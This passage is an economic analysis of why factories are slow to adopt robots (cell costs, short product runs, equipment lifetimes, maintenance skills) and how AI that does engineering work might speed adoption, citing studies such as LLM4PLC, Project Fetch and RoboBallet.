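The first industrial robot was installed in 1961. Sixty years later, 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots, and even among makers of transport equipment only 31% did, according to EIG, an American think tank. Electric motors reached 78% of the capacity for driving machinery 45 years after they were first used in a factory. Early electric factories often kept the layout of steam-powered ones, with one big motor turning a shaft that drove every machine. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

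**Engineering and installation.** By a common rule of thumb, a robot arm makes up about a third of the cost of a working robot cell, so a cell with a $50,000 arm costs about $150,000. The rest of the money pays for grippers, fixtures, fences, design, programming and testing.

**Short product runs.** Suppose $50,000 of that $150,000 is design, programming and testing, and the cell saves $60,000 a year in wages. If the product never changes, the cell pays for itself in two and a half years. If the product changes every year and the manufacturer has to spend the $50,000 again each time, the net saving after the first year falls to $10,000 a year and payback takes ten years, which is longer than all but a few small manufacturers would wait.

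The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumes that metalworking machinery lasts about 16 years and factory buildings about 31. A company that replaced a sixteenth of its machines each year would take eight years to renew half of them, even if every new machine came with excellent AI.

**Maintenance skills.** The United States has more than half a million industrial mechanics and millwrights, and government forecasters expect the number to grow by more than 10% over a decade. A small plant that buys its first robot may have nobody who can fix it, so when a sensor fails, the plant can wait days for a technician.

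About three-quarters of American manufacturing firms have fewer than 20 employees. A $150,000 cell is a big risk for a firm that size, especially if it depends on one customer's orders. Many manufacturers also lack the records that AI would learn from. In NAM's survey, 65% said they did not have the right data.

### If AI did the engineering

Someone who expects very capable AI can reply that most of these costs are for engineers' time, and that an AI that designed the cell, wrote the program and diagnosed the faults would make that work cheap.

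This reply is convincing for short product runs. If AI cut the cost of engineering by 90% in the example above, the first cell would cost $105,000 and each new product $5,000. Payback would fall from ten years to under two. A huge number of jobs would become worth automating, without any improvement in the robot arm. The estimate is a little generous, because a new product often also needs a new gripper or fixture. AI could design the part, but someone would still have to machine it and bolt it on.

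AI could also ease the shortage of maintenance skills before robots can do repairs. It could read the fault codes, work out which part had failed and talk an ordinary worker through replacing it, perhaps through a headset, much as Shulman imagines. It might also reduce the early productivity loss in the J-curve by warning managers against dropping practices that work, though this is more speculative because managers would have to follow the advice.

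Physical steps would take longer to speed up. Suppose a production line takes 12 months from order to full output, with four months for design and programming, five for suppliers to make and deliver the equipment, and three for installation and testing. If AI cut design and programming to two weeks and halved the time for installation and testing, the project would still take seven months. Better software does not shorten the wait for a press when its maker has a full order book, or the time needed to test whether a machine can run for 1,000 hours.

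Long equipment lifetimes slow only the conversion of existing factories. Cheap engineering would not make a company scrap a press that works, though AI might find a way to add sensors and new controls to it. But in an industry that doubled every year, machines from before the boom would be at most an eighth of the total after three years, so their age would hardly matter. The obstacle would then be how quickly people or machines could build new plants, which depends partly on the construction times discussed earlier.

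Some early evidence suggests that AI can do parts of the engineering. In *LLM4PLC* (2024), Mohamad Fakih, Rahul Dharmaji and colleagues had language models write programs for factory controllers. Checking the programs automatically and sending errors back to the model raised the share of successful programs from 47% to 72%. Models have become much better at programming since then, but checking is still as important as writing the code, because a controller program that fails even 1% of the time could wreck a machine.

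In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with no robotics experience split into two teams to program a robot dog to fetch a ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. With only one team on each side, some of that difference could be due to differences between the people. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and reading its sensors, which is a large part of what robot integrators charge for.

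AI has also begun to plan the work of whole robot cells. In *RoboBallet* (2025), Matthew Lai, Keegan Go and colleagues trained a program to divide 40 tasks among eight robot arms and plan their movements so that they did not collide. It could do this within seconds for layouts it had not seen before, so engineers could try many arrangements of the arms and keep the fastest. The arms only had to reach a series of points, as in spot welding, which is far easier to plan than fitting a cable. Robots that learn from examples may need less programming, if Generalist AI is right that an hour of recordings is enough for a new task.

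None of these systems chose the equipment for a production line, ordered it and got the line running. The price of a finished robot cell would be a good indicator of when AI starts to do more of that work. If engineering became almost free in the example above, the cell's price would fall from three times the price of the arm to about twice. Small manufacturers, which have had the least reason to automate, would probably notice first.
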